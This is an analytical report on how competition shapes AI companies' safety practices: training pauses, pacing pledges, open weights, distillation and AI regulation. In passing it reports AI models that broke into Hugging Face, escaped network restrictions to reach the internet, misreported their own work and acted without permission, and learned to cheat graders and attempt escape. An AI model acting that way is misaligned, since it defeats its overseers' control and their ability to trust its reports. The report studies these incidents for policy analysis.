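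Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI's later statements moved towards stricter rules. In August 2026 it announced that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which is a likelier explanation for the change than Anthropic's example.

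The safety practices that spread most easily were the least burdensome ones: documents, filters and tests. An unconditional promise to stop, and security strong enough to keep out hostile states, would have been far more burdensome, and neither became normal. This is roughly what we should expect if companies compete for staff and customers, who can reward a practice they have heard of but can't make up for a company's loss of its lead.

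Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to build superintelligence so that it can set an example, arguing that this pushes rivals to go faster as well as to be safer. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and particularly because Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place. He also suspects that Amodei's recruits may praise a safety practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters in hiring.

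Nobody has measured how much safer Anthropic's example made its rivals or how much sooner dangerous models arrived because of its presence, and we would need to know both to settle this. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and that the company has given up revenue and large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it has to give something up, and sometimes doesn't.

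### Four chief executives agree

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed for two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, so progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced him that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

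He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, as some banks give government supervisors, so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

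*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of those rivals agreed with the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

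Agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little. None of the three statements set a speed or a date, and each company could endorse a common limit while going as fast as before until one existed. Berkowitz also notes that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's best way to avoid harsher rules, since Congress was under pressure to act and the midterm elections were 51 days away. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

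### What the companies actually stopped

By then, both companies had slowed some of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) give the durations of the slowdowns up to August. Later durations come from press reports of the companies' announcements.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
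|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
| After its July incidents | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
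| Late September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had fixed and tested a security gap |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| From November | Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to research stronger ones | 14 days per model |

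Anthropic's freeze in April came before the summer's incidents and the public argument about pacing. Staff were producing new training tasks faster than the company could check them, and some tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks it was using and restored them only after repairing them. It later trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating, to see what would happen without such checks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when doing so met the grader's criteria.

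This is an unusually clear account of a company moving faster than its safety work, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of the hurry was due to competition. Repairing the tasks also made commercial sense, because a model that learns to cheat in training is less useful to customers.

That spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in hacking tests run by outside organisations, which the effort had not covered.

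OpenAI's August pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The framework seems to have influenced the decision, and OpenAI did not invoke the exception for rivals in its announcement. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about a sixth less for those models.

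On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the public internet, where it used a chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't do this. The company stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested the system against further attacks.

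A week later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Outsiders rarely learn both the planned release date and what a company did after a bad test result, as they did here. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers would have disliked a model that misreported its own work.

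Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. He wrote that no incident had prompted it. He explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

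*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait is an experiment, which Amodei calls a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The wait delays progress by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 7 days. The wait therefore slows Anthropic more as its models get better at research, which is when a limit would matter most.

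### What employees add

Employees see schedules and test results that outsiders don't, and many have publicly asked for a slowdown. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so support wasn't limited to junior staff. The letter is good evidence that insiders feel competitive pressure, but it doesn't show which tests or safeguards they would have kept without that pressure.

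The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that employees can sometimes stop a release, since Zeff reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. But the company had lost several of the people who used to raise such concerns. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), four had left by August: the head of ethics, two people who had led safety or alignment teams, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the departures alone don't show that these four lost an argument about speed.

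Staff don't all want more caution, so a company that relies on them to slow it down depends on which of them take part in its decisions. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees have come to believe that humanity will safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems, although others strongly contest this and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

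### Why the companies slowed down

The events of 2026 rule out the simplest version of the race, in which no company can slow down unless all of them do. OpenAI gave up a finished model, and Anthropic delayed a new one without being forced to by an incident. Anthropic's delay came after the midterm elections, which makes Sacks's theory of an election trick less likely. But the companies could have had several reasons for slowing down, which lead to different predictions.

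The companies may have been able to slow down only because they were ahead. Anthropic was one of the leaders when it announced its delay, and under Version 3.0 a clear lead is one of the two conditions for adopting stronger safeguards. It had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation less well, since they followed security failures that it would have had to deal with whether or not it was ahead.

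Slowing down may also be good for business. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, because other news may have moved it, but investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Safety work also has commercial value. Better security for model weights keeps rivals from stealing them, and fewer incidents mean fewer lawsuits and less reason for Congress to step in. If this explanation is right, competition conflicts with safety less often than the race models imply, but the companies will stop being careful where caution is no longer profitable.

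The slowdowns may be too small to matter. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported at the start of September that both companies were slowing parts of their work and "neither is stopping". METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, a company working at double speed for the other 46 weeks would still advance 1.77 times as far as it did the year before. In Gan's model, too, a lab that slows down alone removes only a small part of the danger.

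The brevity of a slowdown matters less if the company spends the time on the right work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the aim is to take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. The April freeze lasted about a month and removed many flawed tasks. But outsiders can't tell from a press release whether a company has used a delay well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

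Anthropic distinguishes between a company that puts safety before speed in its own decisions and an industry with a process that prevents a race to the bottom. Each slowdown in the table is one company's decision about its own work, and the slowdowns come from only two of the four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing in September. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's second essay on the day it appeared by proposing shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. They also defended competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps to keep power from becoming concentrated.

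Anthropic's decision in January should help show whether it can hold back under competition without a lead. If a rival has overtaken it by then and it still extends the delay to finish its safety work, it can. If it resumes as soon as a rival catches up, with its safety goals unmet, the delay depended on its lead. A delay that continued while Anthropic lost customers and its shares fell would be hard to explain as good business.

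The release date of the delayed model matters as much as the date its training starts. If training begins six weeks late but the company rushes the later stages to keep the original release date, the delay will have put testers under more time pressure. The evaluators Anthropic has let in are well placed to notice and report this, provided they can publish their findings.

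## Publishing research and model weights, or keeping them secret

Outsiders learn about an AI company's safety largely from what it publishes. It is often unclear whether publishing is safer than secrecy, whereas longer testing is usually safer because it can find more faults. Outsiders can check published work for mistakes, and other companies can adopt its safety methods, but rivals can also use it to catch up and criminals may find something to misuse. Keeping work secret can protect a company's lead and perhaps prevent some misuse, but it also hides the company's risks from outsiders.

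Competition gives the leading companies a reason to hide how they got ahead, and those behind them a reason to release their models for free.

### Four things a company can publish

| What the company publishes | Who can benefit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings, such as a way to catch models that cheat | Every developer that adopts them | Attackers may learn how to get around a safeguard |
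| Capability methods, such as a cheaper way to train | Researchers and smaller companies | Rivals catch up, and dangerous abilities spread sooner |
| Test results, such as whether a model can help make a weapon | Customers, governments and safety researchers | Attackers learn which model to use, and rivals learn how close they are |
| Model weights | Anyone who wants to study, adapt or privately run the model | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |

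A company can decide separately whether to publish each kind of information. It might publish its test results but keep its weights secret, or publish its weights but reveal almost nothing about how it trained the model. Some safety findings can also improve the product, and a company that shares them gives up a commercial advantage.

### What openness does to a race

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), analysed openness at a time when most leading labs still published a great deal. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the lead. A leader with close rivals would then find it harder to pause for safety work or to accept a safeguard that made its AI slower or less capable.

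In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90% if publication cut the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.05. Gan's result that full publication would end the race doesn't apply to ordinary publication, which narrows leads without removing the prize.

Openness might also leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help capability research more than safety research. However, it's unclear how much faster AI would advance. A single lab that published more than was profitable would probably speed up the field, but a rule that made every lab publish could slow it down, because companies would invest less in discoveries that others could copy.

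There are also political reasons for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and outsiders can supervise a project better if they know its plans. Some people also hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw.

Bostrom therefore favours openness about safety measures and goals, but worries about openness about code, science and possibly capabilities. His caution about capability methods matches a leading company's commercial interest in keeping them secret. But the company may also prefer to hide its plans and unflattering test results, which outsiders need to judge the danger.

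### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publication can also affect how easily people deliberately misuse AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a paper helps only attackers who can use its findings and couldn't have discovered them on their own. Suppose 1,000 groups want to misuse a technique. Ten could discover it on their own, and 900 couldn't use it even with the paper. Publishing the paper helps the other 90, so the number of capable groups rises from 10 to 100.

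Publishing a new scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups that nearly found it themselves. Publishing code helps people who can't turn a paper into a working program, and publishing weights helps those who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders benefit from publication only if a defence exists and they can spread it. This is often true of software flaws, because a programmer can write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of computers. It was much less true of a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out how to make the master key, and the only complete solution was to replace the system in each building. Publication favours attackers even more with nuclear weapons, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

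Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects AI output helps, but attackers can test their fakes against it to find the ones that get through. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. This is not a general case for secrecy, because they leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and faster science.

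They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, since every lab could make the same excuse.

### How the leading labs became more secretive

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It then published larger versions over several months, a policy it called staged release, and published the full model in November.

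Two master's students at Brown University had already built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. OpenAI had described its method well enough for others to copy, so withholding the weights could only briefly delay misuse. One of the students objected that OpenAI's delay was much longer than the month or so common before disclosing software flaws. Still, OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, which makes its safety reason for withholding the weights easier to believe.

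OpenAI was already selling access to its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave exam scores and described some of the model's risks, but it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

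In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also made publishing harder and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. An employee said the company had stopped one paper that made its Gemini model look worse than GPT-4, and had blocked another, about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed papers on security flaws. Delaying a paper on a training method for six months could protect both the company's lead and the public, but hiding an unfavourable comparison mainly protects the company's reputation.

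*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, such as whether a company reveals its main sources of training data, the computing power it used and which outsiders tested its model. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

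The fall in the average probably exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM has competitors too, so competition doesn't force every company to be secretive. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. But IBM sells mainly to businesses and isn't among the companies racing to build the most capable model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

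The index also shows that open weights reveal little about how a company works. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their main models but averaged only 30. Companies usually publish some test results too, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

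### Why companies behind the leaders give models away

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Within three days it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the model's weights later that month. This was partly self-interested, because other companies could now serve the customers Moonshot would have had to turn away, and more developers would get used to building on its models.

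Bostrom had described the same motive in 2017, using the example of a software firm that gives away a program to sell support for it. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

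A follower that releases its model weights for free can also make the leaders hurry, even if none of them copies its methods. Suppose a leading company charges $10 for a task, and a free model that is nearly as good can do it for $3 in computing costs. Any company with enough computers can then offer the task for slightly more than $3. The leader has to lower its price or stay far enough ahead to justify charging more, and staying ahead means releasing better models sooner.

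They could copy those as well. Moonshot published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run its models, and claims that K3's new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If that is right, a rival that could use the design equally well would need only 40% as much computing power to reach the same level.

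People disagree sharply about whether publishing model weights is good for the public. The computer scientist Yann LeCun called the benefits of open-source AI "overwhelming", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". LeCun long worked for Meta, which was then giving its models away, while OpenAI sells access to its best models.

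### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before training the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

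Moonshot then measured the difference. In its test, a model gets a program's source code, a working copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run its own code on the machine. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results by Moonshot's count:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
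| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

In this rare case, a company measured how much capability it gave up for safety. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker can also try again or choose another target, so a model that succeeds 81% of the time may be almost as dangerous as one that succeeds 90.5%.

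Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The results fit that aim, since the removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. But the standard is relative, so if another company publishes a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish one nearly as good without breaking its rule. Open models could become much more dangerous this way without any company feeling responsible.

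Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost much goodwill over the removal, because its customers mostly want ordinary coding. The company reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot may also have been careful because, a week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

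Outside safety testing came too late to affect the release. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro online about 12 days before it was due to publish the weights, a short form of staged release. In July, British and American government testers had used a similar interval to examine K3. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not publish its tests of K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks until 8 December, more than a month after the weights came out.

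On those networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a restricted group in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. K3.1 Pro never refused, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-protected company.

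Neither model could complete the hardest network, which GPT-6 Astra had completed. This supports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro isn't the best hacker overall. But Anthropic can watch how people use Mythos 5 and block dangerous requests, while nobody can do that for a model running on someone else's computer. K3.1 Pro therefore extended what people could do without supervision.

Anthropic's restrictions kept this level of ability out of general circulation for about five months, which is typical. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a gap of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The delay is useful only if defenders use it to find and fix flaws.

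Moonshot argues that open weights also let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that experts rarely look at. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, hacking is one of the misuses where openness is most likely to help defenders, because software is easier to fix than social habits. The flaws in Moonshot's test were already public, so the danger falls mostly on people who are slow to install fixes. But removing hacking skills also makes the model less useful for finding flaws, so Moonshot gave up some of the defensive benefit it cites as a reason for openness.

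### Distillation and the fear of copying

A company can lose part of its lead without publishing anything. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer pays mainly for the answers, while the stronger model's owner paid for all the experiments that made them good. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it in their terms of use.

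Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to Forkast. Anthropic had earlier complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. These accusations may be correct, though the accusers have commercial or political reasons to emphasise copying.

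It is harder to establish how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the best closed models.

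K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting security flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model that refuses to help with hacking gives a copier few examples of it to train on. But K3.1 Pro then more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test, and Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own later training. Some of that training data might have come from other companies' models, but distillation alone doesn't convincingly explain such a large gain in a skill that those models often refuse to show.

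Fear of copying gives leaders a reason to hide more. If a lead is worth $100 million a month and distillation cuts it from six months to four, the leader loses $200 million and would pay up to that much to prevent it. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it chose not to show users the model's full reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning also keeps outside researchers from checking it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. A company can protect itself even better by using its strongest model only internally, but then outsiders can't test the model at all.

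Easy copying could also make racing less attractive. In the two-lab example from the first section, skipping tests was not worthwhile if it won less than 60 of the market. If the slower lab can copy the faster one and win back some customers, the faster lab's gain may fall below that level. But copying also keeps rivals close, which makes the leader cut safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

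### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

A company's explanation for its secrecy seldom shows whether the secrecy is meant to protect the public or the company's profits, because it often does both. Asking who could use the hidden information is more informative. Instructions for getting around a biological-weapons filter would help an attacker but be of little use to a competitor. The cost of a training run would interest competitors and investors but hardly help a criminal. A poor safety score mainly threatens the company's reputation, so danger to the public is seldom a good reason to hide it.

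A company that is really worried about misuse can still show sensitive details privately to government testers or to auditors who have promised confidentiality. If it refuses them too, it should be able to explain what harm they might do. It can also announce what would end the secrecy. People who find a software flaw usually wait for a fix before publishing the details, and OpenAI completed its staged release of GPT-2 after watching for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it. A fixed six-month delay for any "strategic" paper looks more commercial, because it ends whether or not defenders are ready.

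Openness needs the same scrutiny. Moonshot had good business reasons to publish its weights, whether or not the weights help defenders. The evidence that it also cared about safety is that it removed something useful and published how little difference the removal made. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open models threaten their business. Those warnings can be both self-interested and correct. AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro are more persuasive than either side's arguments because the institute has no model to sell.

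## Domestic regulation and the fear of falling behind other countries

AI companies must obey the laws of the countries where they do business, whether they keep their models private or release them openly. Lawmakers often worry that strict rules will drive companies away or make their country fall behind others. Since 2023, governments have postponed, vetoed and revoked AI rules with this worry in mind. They have also passed new rules, and in December 2026 the US Congress had pending bills far stricter than the order President Trump revoked in 2025.

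### Two theories of regulatory competition

According to one theory, governments lower their standards to attract and keep companies. The usual example is American company law, under which a company can register in any state. Most of the largest choose Delaware. In 1974 the law professor William Cary blamed this on Delaware rules that favoured managers over shareholders, though other scholars think shareholders gain from the competition between states. For AI, the theory predicts that a government will loosen its rules when companies threaten to leave or when another government loosens its own.

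The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995). California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wouldn't give up such a large market, so they built cleaner cars and then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Vogel called this the California effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford argues that EU rules spread around the world in much the same way. Besides a large market, this requires a regulator that is willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than a separate one for the strict market.

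That last condition holds for only part of the AI business. A company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so European rules about training should spread to other countries. But it can easily switch off a feature for Europeans, so rules about features should lead to delays in Europe. Testing rules are somewhere in between. If Europe required four weeks of outside testing, a company could launch in America at once and in Europe a month later. Americans would also benefit from the testers' findings, but only after they had started using the model.

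Companies that threaten to move abroad to avoid regulation would also gain less from moving than they suggest. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so a company can escape it only by giving up its EU customers. The threat to leave is more serious when a rule applies to local activity, such as running a data centre.

The dominant fear in American debate is that companies will stay in the country but fall behind foreign ones, which neither theory quite covers. A government with this fear is like the lab that tests while its rival doesn't. It might welcome a strict rule that applied to both countries but refuse to adopt the same rule alone.

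### Europe postpones its rules

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers of these systems must check their data, document how the system works, provide for human oversight and have the system assessed before they sell it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Parliament voted for the amendment by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later,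 so companies did not know for certain that they had more time until less than two weeks before the first deadline.

The EU gave both practical and competitive reasons for the amendment. The bodies writing the technical standards had missed their August 2025 deadline, and many member states hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). A government without rivals would have had the same problem. The Council also described the amendment as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", and traced it to reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on Europe's economy.

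The details suggest that both reasons mattered. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards or other compliance tools. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but delay the duties even if the standards arrive early. They also softened the duty to train staff in using AI and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, two changes that late standards do not explain very well.

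However, the same law banned AI systems that undress people in photos, and it cut the extra time promised to existing systems for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three. The EU also left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The postponement gave more time to many European firms that build or use AI for hiring, lending and medicine, while most of the leading general-purpose models come from the United States and China. It is therefore fair evidence that Europe worries about burdening its own businesses, but weak evidence that it has given up safety to compete in developing the most advanced models.

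People who thought the Act too strict were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Consumer groups, by contrast, had opposed the delay, warning that companies would stop investing in compliance if the deadline could move.

### Washington against the states

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later signed another whose stated aim was to sustain America's "global AI dominance". Foreign competition is a clearer part of the official reason here than for any other decision in this section. But Republicans had already promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, which they accused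 of spreading left-wing ideas, so Trump might well have revoked it without a foreign rival.

Republicans then tried to stop the states from filling the gap:

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money | The order cannot cancel a state law without a court or Congress |
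| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft bill would have overridden laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors replaced it in July |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act limited the override to three functions | The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone |

Supporters of an override had a reasonable point about cost, since a company that has to file fifty different safety reports spends money without making anyone safer. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill for setting uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

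Whether an override weakens safety depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose one state requires safeguards worth 8 on some scale, another requires 4, and the rest require nothing. A federal standard of 8 would apply the strictest state's rule nationwide, while a standard of 2 would loosen the rules for companies that now have to meet 8. Critics saw the June draft as closer to the second case. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

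### California and New York

California is the best place to test whether governments cut standards to keep companies, because so many AI companies are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI warned that the bill could slow progress and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.

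Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He began his explanation by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size, whether or not people used them in risky ways, and could miss dangerous smaller ones. He also worried about holding back innovation. The veto fits the theory, but the objection about size was serious, and people with no concern for the industry could also have made it.

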